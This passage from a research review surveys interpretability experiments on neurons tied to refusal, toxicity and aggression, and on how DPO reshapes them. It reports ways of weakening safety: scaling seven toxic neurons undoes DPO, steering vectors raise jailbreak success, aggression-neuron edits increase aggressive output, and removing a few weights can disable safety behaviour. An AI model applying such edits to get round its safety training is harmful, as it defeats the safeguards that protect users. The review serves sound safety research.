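They call these rows neurons, which differs from the usual meaning of the term. In a gated feed-forward layer, each row of the gate or up matrix computes one neuron's gate or up value. If either value is zero, the neuron's activation is zero, so removing either row ablates the neuron. A row of the output matrix controls one coordinate of the layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 78% of the top 1% of rows chosen by one of their methods were gate or up rows, so most of that edit ablates neurons and the rest affects other parts of the model.

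Eswar and colleagues chose the rows in several steps:

- They compared the scores of tokens that open a refusal with those of tokens that open a compliant answer, on 64 matched pairs of risky and harmless prompts for each kind of request.
- They used attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of a model contributed to an output, and kept each row's contribution towards compliance.
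- They ranked the rows within each layer, once for the risky prompts and once for the harmless ones, and subtracted the second rank from the first.
- They subtracted a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text prediction.

For example, a row might promote compliance more strongly than 90% of the rows in its layer on risky prompts but only 30% on harmless ones, for a score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If its rank for ordinary text is 0.4 and the penalty strength is 0.5, the final score is 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4. Subtracting the harmless-prompt rank is important because many rows help the model comply with *any* request, and removing those would make it less helpful.

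This procedure estimates the direction of the push before the edit, and a comparison with random edits then tests that estimate. The random edits removed the same number of rows from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of request | Rows removed | Refusal, selected rows | Refusal, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
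| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The difference is at least 46 points throughout the table, so removing arbitrary rows at the same depth doesn't explain the increase in refusals. Eswar and colleagues ran this control with only one model and one attribution method. For each kind of request, they also tried 36 settings and picked the one with the most refusals, subject to limits on over-refusal and perplexity. The rates are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, though neighbouring settings were usually within 10 to 20 points.

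Another comparison shows why the direction of a neuron's effect matters. When Eswar and colleagues selected rows by average activity, without considering what the rows promoted, the edit reduced refusal of hate requests from 49% to 12%. This selection method gave almost the same ranking with 8 calibration samples as with 128, so, as with the classifiers, a reproducible ranking can still pick the wrong neurons.

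#### Refusing too much

Safety improved much less than the refusal rates suggest. On the matched harmless prompts, over-refusal stayed at 8% or less for hate and crime. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, over-refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edit apparently made the model more likely to refuse any request that resembled a risky one.

The edits also made the model worse at reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the hate and crime edits reduced accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points. The medical and legal edits reduced it to about zero and cut MMLU accuracy by about 45 points. Random edits that removed the same share of rows as the medical and legal edits, 10%, produced almost no refusals, so damage alone doesn't make the model refuse. But the model with the high refusal rates had also lost much of its general ability.

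The two main attribution methods shared only 3–6% of their top rows, yet intervening on either method's rows increased refusal. The H-Neurons classifiers showed similar redundancy, but this result comes from a causal test. Many different sets of neurons seem able to shift the balance between refusing and complying, so failing to find a particular set in a second model wouldn't show that the model has no neurons that oppose refusal.

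This concentration is also a weakness. Earlier work cited by Eswar and colleagues shows that removing a small set of weights can disable a model's safety behaviour.

### Training the neurons instead of scaling them

A fixed factor changes a neuron by the same proportion on every prompt. Training can change when the neuron activates, which might avoid some of the over-refusal. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on three models that accept both images and text, using harmful requests in ten languages.

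They scored each neuron by averaging its activation over a set of prompts, multiplying the average by the output weights, and taking the length of the result. They took the top 3% of neurons in each layer on harmful requests and removed any that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones. Like CETT, this score has no sign, so it doesn't show what a neuron pushes towards. And because the activations are averaged first, a neuron with an activation of 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half would score zero, however strongly it affected each answer.

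Ablation provides some of the missing information. The table shows the attack success rate (lower is safer) in Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the ten languages. The risk comes mainly from the image in one set of requests and from the text in the other.

| Intervention | Image risk | Text risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random neurons switched off | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 51.2% | 58.4% |
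| Random neurons trained | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Selected neurons trained | 6.2% | 5.5% |

Switching off the selected neurons made the model much less safe, while switching off random ones didn't. As a group, the selected neurons therefore support safe answers, although some of them could still oppose refusal. General ability changed little, with accuracy on a multilingual maths test at 69.2% when either set was switched off, compared with 67.7% in the original model.

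The training results depend much less on which neurons are selected. Shi and colleagues trained small adjustments to the gate and up weights of the selected neurons on examples of safe responses. Attack success fell by 24.5 points for image risk and 14.1 points for text risk. Training the same proportion of random neurons in the same layers achieved 94% and 87% of those reductions. This control suggests that most of the improvement came from the training examples and that almost any neurons in those layers could learn from them, although Shi and colleagues call the selected neurons irreplaceable targets.

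Training avoided most of the side effects of the other edits. The tuned model still answered 98% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, down from 100%. Refusals on a benchmark of ordinary image questions rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%, and general ability was stable or slightly better. This is encouraging for safety training, but it is a weak test of amplification because training can change an activation's size, timing and even sign.

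### Aggression neurons

The remaining experiments test interventions that make models less safe. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) looked for "aggression neurons" in four chat models. They generated text, scored its toxicity automatically, and kept one million aggressive and one million non-aggressive samples. For each neuron, they calculated the share of tokens in each set for which the output of its activation function was above zero.

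They then calculated how unevenly each neuron's activity was split between the two sets. If p is the aggressive share after scaling the two rates to add up to 1, the measure is the entropy

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A neuron that is active on 9% of aggressive tokens and 1% of non-aggressive ones has p = 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33 (with natural logarithms). A neuron that is active on 5% of both has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum. Lee and colleagues selected the neurons with the lowest entropy. The reverse pattern, 1% and 9%, also gives 0.33, so the original rates are needed to tell which set activates the neuron more.

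This shows when a neuron is active but not how it affects the output, because the selection doesn't use the output weights. In a gated model, the count also excludes the up value, so it doesn't capture the activation's sign. A neuron that is active on insults might promote the next insult or suppress it. For example, the GPT-2 neurons that suppress years are most active when a year is likely.

Lee and colleagues then masked or activated the selected neurons, varying the proportion from 1% to 10% and the layers. The table gives the share of aggressive responses.

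| Model | Unmodified | Highest after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1% | 5% |

The right-hand column gives the maximum across activating and masking the aggression neurons, so it can't show that amplifying them increases aggression. If the neurons promote aggression, activating them should increase it and masking them should reduce it. If masking produced the maximum, the neurons might suppress aggression, or masking might have damaged safety training.

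Choosing the maximum also exaggerates small effects. If a manipulation does nothing and the true rate is 5%, a researcher who measures the rate on 100 prompts in each of 20 settings will typically get a highest result of about 9%. This could account for much of the increase in Phi-3.5 mini, but not for the one in Qwen2.5, where the average over all settings in the middle layers was 21%. In the bottom layers of Llama 3.1, the maximum was 17%, but the average was 8%, the same as in the unmodified model.

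Manipulating these neurons can therefore make at least one model much more aggressive. The main results compare the most aggressive setting with the unmodified model. Showing that the selected neurons are responsible would require comparing them with equally large groups of random neurons and reporting the results for masking and activation separately.

### Features that oppose "I can't answer"

The clearest example of amplifying something that opposes caution comes from questions about unfamiliar people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features, similar to those in Nguyen's second hallucination detector. A feature can involve many neurons, each of which can contribute to many features.

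Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and known answers inhibit this group. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name turns the "can't answer" features off and the model answers. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, they stay on and the model declines. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the invented name, the model made up an answer, claiming he plays chess.

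Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) report similar results for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* They found separate features for known and unknown entities, such as athletes, films and cities. Activating the known-entity feature could make the model produce false details about unknown entities it would otherwise refuse to discuss. Activating the unknown-entity feature made it refuse questions about known entities.

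In these experiments, amplifying features that oppose "I can't answer" makes the model less cautious, and amplifying features that signal an unknown name makes it more cautious. This shows that a model can decline by default while other parts of it suppress that default. However, the experiments concern declining for lack of knowledge, which is different from refusing a harmful request, and they amplify features, which are cleaner targets than neurons. To find out whether individual neurons suppress refusal of harmful requests in the same way, researchers would need to select neurons by their signed contribution against refusal, amplify them, and measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

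### Which predictions the experiments support

The table groups the experiments by what the evidence suggests the neurons or features oppose. "Safety" means the behaviour each experiment measured, and an increase in safety can come with over-refusal or lost ability.

| What they oppose | Experiment | Intervention | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false premise | Liu and colleagues | Ten neurons doubled | Rose; correct premises not reported |
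| Complying with harmful requests | Chu and colleagues | Top 1% of neurons multiplied by 1.5 | Rose under both attacks; fell in Llama 3 at higher factors with heads doubled |
| Unsafe answers, judging by ablation; push never measured | Shi and colleagues | Selected neurons switched off | Fell |
| Unsafe answers, judging by ablation; push never measured | Shi and colleagues | Selected neurons trained | Rose, but almost as much with random neurons |
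| Keeping a correct answer after an objection | Liu and colleagues | 20 neurons switched off | Rose; correction of false premises fell |
| Refusal | Eswar and colleagues | Selected weight rows set to zero | Refusal rose, with heavy over-refusal |
| "I can't answer" | Lindsey and colleagues; Ferrando and colleagues | Known-answer or known-entity features activated | Fell |
| Not established | Lee and colleagues | Neurons masked or activated | Fell in the most aggressive setting |

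## What safety training changes in these neurons

In all the experiments described so far, researchers chose how to change the neurons, such as by doubling a neuron's activation or switching it off. Safety training also changes neurons, but by whatever amounts reduce the training loss. Comparing a model before and after training therefore provides a separate kind of evidence, showing which neurons training changed and in which direction.

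Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, made this comparison for toxic text in GPT-2 medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred (here, non-toxic) and one rejected (toxic). DPO minimises

−log sigmoid(β × (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

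where r is the log of a continuation's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original, and β is a constant, here 0.1.

### The earlier account

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one that studied aggression neurons) concluded that DPO mainly bypasses a few toxic neurons. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream and used the classifier's weights as a toxicity direction. In GPT-2 medium, the neurons whose output weights were most similar to this direction promoted swear words and insults.

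DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights of these neurons. The cosine similarities between their weights before and after training were above 0.99. Their activations fell because small changes across many earlier layers altered the residual stream that reached them.

The output weights in those earlier layers had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the stream's shift, because GPT-2's neurons usually have a small negative activation when they are inactive. If one coordinate of a neuron's output weights rises by 0.1 and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the change adds −0.01 to that coordinate of the stream. Across thousands of nearly inactive neurons, these small changes can add up to shift the stream.

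Because the toxic neurons were intact, Lee and colleagues could undo the training. They multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by 10, which makes the neurons respond far more strongly. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with almost no change in perplexity. The main results don't include a comparison with seven random neurons.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues tested this account with activation patching. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced. Patching the 256 neurons most similar to the toxicity direction reproduced 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The earlier account therefore explains part of the reduction in GPT-2, the model it was based on, but very little of it in Llama or Gemma.

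Most of the effect must come from somewhere else. DPO shifted activations throughout the feed-forward layers, by an average of 0.7% in Llama and 17% in Mistral. To see what these shifts did, Yang and colleagues projected each neuron's average contribution onto the toxicity direction before and after training. The projection fell for 52–58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose for the rest.

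### Four groups of neurons

Neurons with a falling projection form four groups: TP, TN, AP and AN. The first letter shows whether a neuron's output weights point towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and the second shows whether its activation was positive (P) or negative (N) before training.

| Group | Output weights × activation | Push before training | Activation after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
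| TP | + × + | Towards toxicity | Falls | Weaker push towards toxicity |
| AN | − × − | Towards toxicity | Rises towards zero | Weaker push towards toxicity |
| AP | − × + | Against toxicity | Rises | Stronger push against toxicity |
| TN | + × − | Against toxicity | Falls further below zero | Stronger push against toxicity |

For example, a TP neuron might have a component of 0.5 along the toxicity direction. If its activation falls from 2 to 1.9, its contribution drops from 1.0 to 0.95. If a TN neuron has the same output weights and its activation goes from −2 to −2.1, its contribution drops from −1.0 to −1.05. Both changes lower toxicity by 0.05, but only the second increases the magnitude of the neuron's activation.

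AP and TN neurons are suppressive because their contributions counteract toxicity. DPO in effect amplified them and weakened the TP and AN neurons.

However, the pattern in the table results mostly from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons. They chose neurons whose projection fell. Because the output weights hardly changed, a T neuron's projection could fall only if its activation fell, and an A neuron's only if its activation rose. Across all the neurons, the change in activation has almost no correlation with similarity to the toxicity direction (0.001 to 0.004), and Yang and colleagues describe the changes as largely random.

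The group sizes also look random. In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons, as two coin flips would produce. GPT-2's groups are uneven mainly because 87% of its neurons have negative average activations.

Yang and colleagues tried three toxicity directions for GPT-2, roughly for curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of neurons pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. Three coin flips also give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time, so for most neurons the T or A label probably reflects a tiny, accidental component rather than a specialised role.

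A few neurons are clearer cases, such as neuron 14671 in layer 25 of Llama. Reversing its output weights gives a vector that promotes swear words, so a positive activation of the neuron lowers the scores of those words.

Largely random shifts can still reduce toxicity if slightly more of them lower it than raise it. If 1,000 neurons each change their projection by 0.01, 520 down and 480 up, the net change is −0.4.

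### What each group contributes

When the reduction is measured by projection, TP and AN neurons account for most of it in GPT-2, Gemma and Mistral, while the four groups contribute about equally in Llama. To find out how this affects the output, Yang and colleagues patched in one group after another. The table gives the average toxicity score, from 0 to 1, on 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to produce toxic text.

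| Model | Original | TP patched | AN added | TN added | AP added | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.407 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.391 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.502 | 0.307 | 0.238 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

(A second table in the study gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221.)

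Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. Log perplexity rose by no more than 0.02 in any model.

The last two steps, which add the suppressive neurons, account for 19% of the combined reduction in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma, 46% in Mistral and 86% in Llama. This is fairly good evidence that slightly strengthening many suppressive neurons can make a model less toxic. But the order may matter, because the share measured for the last groups includes any effect that depends on the earlier ones. Patching the suppressive groups alone would show whether it does.

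As a check, Yang and colleagues patched the neurons whose projection had *risen*. Toxicity increased in all four models, from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama and from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. So replacing activations with averages doesn't reduce toxicity by itself, and the direction of the shifts matters. (In GPT-2 this patch also raised perplexity from about 22 to over 400, so much of the text was probably broken.)

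The match with DPO is less impressive than it looks, because the four groups leave out every neuron that moved the wrong way. In the example with 1,000 neurons, patching only the 520 helpful ones would change the projection by −5.2, which is 13 times the net effect of training. Even with this advantage, Llama and Gemma fell slightly short of DPO. The sum of projections along one direction is evidently an imperfect guide to how toxic the output will be.

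### An edit that imitates DPO

If DPO works through many small shifts, it should be possible to imitate DPO without training. Yang and colleagues grouped neurons in the original model by the signs of their output weights and activations, this time without using information from the DPO model. They took the 55% of neurons in each group most similar to the toxicity direction, then reduced a neuron's activation by 1% if it pushed towards toxicity and increased it by 1% if it pushed against toxicity.

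| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | Log perplexity, original | Log perplexity, DPO | Log perplexity, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 3.08 | 3.15 | 3.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 1.94 | 2.69 | 1.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 4.61 | 5.15 | 4.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 2.01 | 1.77 |

The edit matched or beat DPO in every model and damaged text prediction less. In Llama, DPO raised perplexity from about 7 to 15, while the edit left it at about 7. Some of the differences look small because they are reported as logarithms.

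The edit did worse than DPO on F1, which measures how many words a model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones. In Llama, the edit lowered F1 from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it to 0.221. Editing 80% of the neurons instead of 55% cut Llama's toxicity to 0.045 but lowered F1 further, to 0.186.

A much cruder toxicity direction worked nearly as well. Yang and colleagues averaged the token vectors of five swear words and subtracted the average of the vectors for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". When they used this direction and edited 60% of the neurons, toxicity was lower than after DPO in Gemma and Mistral and slightly higher in GPT-2 and Llama.

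About half of this edit amplifies suppressive neurons, by a factor of only 1.01. Unlike the experiments that doubled or tripled a small group, it keeps each neuron very close to its normal range, and the effect comes from changing many neurons at once. The results don't separate the two halves, so the amplified neurons might account for most of the effect or very little of it.

Toxicity here means offensive wording. A model can give dangerous advice politely, so a lower toxicity score doesn't show that the edit would make a chat model refuse more harmful requests.

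### Would the same neurons shift again?

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) traces DPO's effect on safety to a sparser set of neurons. It ranks neurons by a change score, then copies the activations of the top-ranked ones from a DPO model into a version that had only been fine-tuned on example answers. Copying about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of DPO's safety, while copying random neurons matched by layer had no effect.

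This can be reconciled with Yang and colleagues' results. Twenty thousand neurons is a small part of a large model but far more than a few hundred toxic ones. Training can also change many neurons while the largest changes produce most of the effect. Neither result supports the idea that DPO works mainly by suppressing a small number of neurons.

It's less clear that a second training run would use the same neurons. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, trained Qwen3 1.7B several times with different random seeds and recorded which learned features were active together. They measured the distance between two models as the fraction of the strongest feature pairings that the two didn't share.

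After 29 steps of DPO, the trained models were 3.2–3.6% away from the original and almost as far from each other (3.0–3.3%). Only one of the four runs ended further from the original than the two most different runs were from each other. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers had a clearer effect, moving the models about 6% from the original and 3.4–3.8% from each other.

These were short runs that taught the model to call software functions, so they are not evidence against the reduction in toxicity. But if the shifts are as random as Yang and colleagues suggest, another run could easily shift many neurons in the opposite direction. Training with several seeds would show which neurons shift consistently.

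### H-Neurons before and after tuning

Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison to find out where H-Neurons come from. They applied the classifiers from six instruction-tuned models, without refitting them, to the corresponding base models, which had only learned to predict text. The classifiers performed better than chance on all three sets of factual questions, with AUROCs above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

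They also measured how much tuning had changed each neuron's up weights and output weights, and ranked the neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). A typical group of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5. The H-Neurons' average rank was about 0.97 in the 24B Mistral model and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. In most models, tuning changed the H-Neurons less than average, though often not by much.

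Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons emerge during pre-training and that tuning largely preserves them. The transfer to base models supports the first claim, but it is measured against guessing. Classifiers using random neurons also beat guessing in the tuned models, with 56–68% accuracy on TriviaQA, so they might transfer to the base models as well.

Safety training could still change the behaviour despite these results, because AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the answers. Gao and colleagues chose it for that reason, since tuning tends to change the overall size of activations. If tuning halved the CETT of every H-Neuron, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, even though each neuron would contribute half as much to its layer's output.

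A neuron's activity can change even if its weights stay nearly the same. DPO left the weights of GPT-2's toxic neurons almost unchanged, but their activations fell because their input had changed. Gao and colleagues' comparison also omits the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active.

Training could also work through other neurons, for example by strengthening those that oppose over-compliance. The selected neurons may not be representative of the neurons that carry the same information, since most of the ones Cavus and colleagues examined had close substitutes.

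Gao and colleagues scaled H-Neurons only in tuned models, so the increase in compliance they found may not occur in base models. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that the neuron steering that affects tuned models changes base models little, so refusal seems to differ between the two.

### Why a shifted neuron may be the wrong one to amplify

If safety training strengthens a neuron, that is weak evidence that amplifying it further would make the model safer. Nearly half of the neurons in Yang and colleagues' models moved towards toxicity while the models as a whole became less toxic, so many shifts are side effects that other neurons outweigh.

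Tripling an activation changes it by 200%, roughly 300 times the average shift that DPO produced in Llama. A neuron that helps reduce toxicity as part of a small, coordinated shift could have a different effect when a researcher triples its activation alone. The groups are based on average activations, so a TN neuron can still push towards toxicity on individual tokens.

Toxic neurons explain at most 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but strengthening the response of seven of them restored toxicity to its level before DPO.

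## Controls that separate suppression from artefacts

If measured refusals fall after a researcher amplifies a group of neurons, those neurons may suppress refusal. But almost any disturbance might have the same effect, the model may have become less confident, or the judge may be misclassifying its answers. A control is an extra experiment for which these explanations predict different results. Some controls vary the intervention, while others check the measurement.

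### Random neurons from the same layers

The basic control amplifies randomly chosen neurons by the same factor. If this changes refusal as much as amplifying the selected neurons does, that is evidence against suppression, because the effect evidently doesn't depend on what the selected neurons output.

Work by Eswar and colleagues shows why the random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones. Before their refusal experiments, they removed the 30% of weight rows in Llama 3.1 8B that each selection method ranked as least important, then measured perplexity (lower is better).

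| Attribution method | Perplexity without its chosen rows | Perplexity without random rows, same number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 | 459 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,301 |

Relevance propagation did far better than choosing rows by average activity, which gave a perplexity of about 140,000, but worse than choosing random rows from the same layers. It had found layers that the model could partly do without, but not the right rows within them. Integrated gradients had found both. A control that drew random rows from the whole model might not have revealed this difference.

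In the refusal experiments, the selected rows beat this control by at least 46 points. But removing random rows lowered the refusal rate on hate requests from 49% to an average of 27%. A researcher who saw the same drop after ablating a chosen group, and had no random comparison, would wrongly conclude that the group supported refusal. The control also changes the measured effect of the selected rows on hate requests, which is 33 points compared with the unmodified model but 54 points compared with an equally large random edit.

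A control needs more than one random set of neurons, because different sets have different effects. Eswar and colleagues used three, and on hate requests the highest refusal rate among them was 39%. If the selected neurons are no different from random ones, they still have a 1 in 4 chance of showing a larger effect than all three random sets. With 19 random sets, the chance is 1 in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fewer sets can be convincing if the selected neurons' effect is far outside the random range, as it was for H-Neurons on misleading context.

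### Changes of equal size

Tripling the activations of two neurons can change the residual stream by different amounts. Suppose a selected neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights of length 0.5, so its contribution has length 1. Tripling its activation adds a vector of length 2 to the stream. If a random neuron has output weights of the same length but an activation of 0.2, tripling it adds a vector of length only 0.2. The random neuron might then seem harmless only because the researcher changed the stream by a tenth as much.

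Multiplying the random neuron's activation by 21 would add the same length but push the neuron far outside its normal range. A better control uses random neurons that normally contribute about as much as the selected ones, which a researcher can check with CETT. The random edits in *Faithfulness to Refusal* match the number of rows in each layer but not the size of the change.

Another control leaves the neurons unchanged and adds a random vector to the residual stream at the same layers and tokens. The vector has the same length as the change that amplification makes there. If it lowers refusals as much as amplifying the selected neurons does, the drop from amplification is not evidence of suppression.

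This comparison matters because refusal seems easy to disturb. Much of the evidence comes from activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested steering in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour the vector was meant to encourage, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57% or fell by as much as 50%. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak.

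*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data, such as examples of answers in JSON, can also weaken refusal. These vectors made refusal openers less likely and moved the model's representation of harmful prompts closer to that of harmless ones. Liu and colleagues found that a direction that makes Qwen models answer in Chinese increased the preference for refusal openers at moderate strength, but roughly halved it at a higher strength.

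None of these vectors is random, and some may overlap with a refusal direction by accident. But they show that a researcher can weaken refusal without looking for anything that represents it. Given this and the random edits to hate requests, a drop in refusals is poor evidence on its own that the amplified neurons oppose refusal.

A purely random vector may also be too weak a control, since it mostly points in directions that the model rarely uses. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied DPO) includes a stricter control in SteerScope, its set of tests for steering methods. SteerScope computes a direction as usual, by subtracting one group's average activity from another's, but first assigns the examples to the two groups at random. The resulting vector reflects ordinary variation in the model's activity without representing the target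 concept. Random groups usually have similar averages, so the vector tends to be small, and a researcher would need to scale it up for an equal-sized comparison.

### Neurons that carry the same information

Most of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had close substitutes, so another control is to intervene on neurons whose activity correlates strongly with that of the selected ones. They propose this test but haven't run it.

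Amplifying correlated neurons in place of the selected one would be an especially useful control for negative-coefficient neurons, because correlated neurons can write in different directions. Suppose the selected neuron and one substitute write against refusal, while another substitute writes towards it. If the selected neuron is suppressive, amplifying the first substitute should also reduce refusals, while amplifying the second should increase them. If both substitutes reduce refusals equally, the effect doesn't come from what the neurons write along the refusal direction. If neither has any effect, the selected neuron may have a special role, perhaps through a later layer that responds to it.

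The researcher should choose the substitutes using one set of prompts and test them on another. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will correlate closely with a selected neuron in a small sample by chance.

### Reversing the contribution

The formula in the first section gives a control that uses only the neurons being tested. Multiplying a neuron's activation by k changes its contribution by k − 1 times the normal value. Before later layers process the change, a factor of 3 adds twice the normal contribution, and a factor of −1 subtracts the same amount from the same neurons at the same tokens.

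| Pair of factors | Change in the contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | Half the normal contribution, subtracted or added |
| 0 and 2 | The normal contribution, subtracted or added |
| −1 and 3 | Twice the normal contribution, subtracted or added |

A suppressive neuron should reduce refusals at a scaling factor of 3 and increase them at −1, while general damage should have about the same effect at both. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests normally, 40% at 3 and 70% at −1. Half the difference between the two altered rates, 15 points, estimates the effect of the direction of scaling. Their average is 55%, and the 5-point drop from the normal rate estimates the effect of disturbing the neurons at all.

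This split is only approximate. A model that already refuses 98% of requests has almost no room to improve at −1, so the directional effect would look too small. Later layers may also respond more strongly to a change in one direction than in the other.

Testing several pairs makes the result more reliable. If the neurons suppress refusal, refusals should fall fairly steadily as the factor rises from −1 to 3, at least close to a factor of 1. If refusals fall whether the factor goes up or down, that counts against suppression. Cavus and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy, which was lower both with the selected neurons off and with them doubled. A reversal only at very high factors is weaker evidence, because Chu and colleagues saw one even with neurons chosen for writing towards refusal.

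Shuffling the changes also keeps their sizes while breaking their link to particular neurons. If amplification would raise three activations by 4, 1 and 0.2, a researcher can give these increases to three other neurons in the same layer. If refusals still fall as much, the drop doesn't depend on which output weights received the extra activation. Shuffling only among the selected neurons is a weaker test, because if they all have positive activations and write against refusal, any assignment of the increases will still push against it.

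### The final normalisation layer

Entropy neurons can make refusals less frequent just by changing the divisor in the final normalisation step. Other neurons can have some of the same effect while also pushing towards particular tokens. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) separate the two effects. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, then after an intervention

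change in a token's score = (r − 1) × (original score) + r × (change in the direct push)

For example, suppose a token's score is 10 and a component contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the component should lower the score by 0.5. But if removal also shrinks the residual stream so that r is 1.02, the score changes by (0.02 × 10) − (1.02 × 0.5) = −0.31. Normalisation has offset over a third of the component's direct effect. Likewise, if amplification adds 0.5 to the direct effect but lengthens the stream so that r is 0.98, the score rises by only 0.29.

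Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication. The kind of ablation matters too. On the tokens where one head in Pythia 160M contributed most, setting its output to zero shrank the divisor every time, while substituting its output from unrelated text shrank it on 91% of them. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value.

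Holding the divisor fixed is also the best check on amplification. If the drop in refusals then disappears, the neurons were changing the model's confidence instead of suppressing refusal. An easier check is to make the model always choose its most likely token, since a drop that appears only in sampled answers may come from a change in confidence. The experiments that scaled H-Neurons on harmful requests all used sampling, at a temperature of 0.7 according to *Week 2*, so they don't rule out this explanation.

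Some models have extra normalisation steps that can hide a neuron's contribution. In Gemma 2 9B, Liu and colleagues found that ablating their highest-ranked neurons had no effect on refusal, however many they removed. They attribute this to the model normalising each feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Their measurements suggest that neurons in earlier layers carry information about safety. A null result in such a model is therefore weak evidence that its neurons don't write against refusal.

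### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also respond to an intervention and undo part of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and compared two quantities:

- the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred token;
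- the total effect, which is how much that score changes when the rest of the model can respond.

When a middle layer was removed, the rest of the model made up about 70% of the lost score. This made the total effect smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Part of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual, which is the "Hydra effect" of the title. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token and lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it.

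This second kind of compensation involves suppression directly. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 1.4, leaving 0.6. If the neuron responds in proportion to the attention layer's output, removing that layer also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. Doubling the layer's output would raise the score by only 0.6, because the neuron would subtract twice as much.

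If refusal works in a similar way, amplifying neurons that promote it could increase refusal less than expected from their output weights, because suppressive neurons downstream would counteract some of the increase. Amplifying a suppressive neuron could also have little effect if later neurons compensate for it. McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall and removed whole layers, so their 70% figure isn't an estimate for either case.

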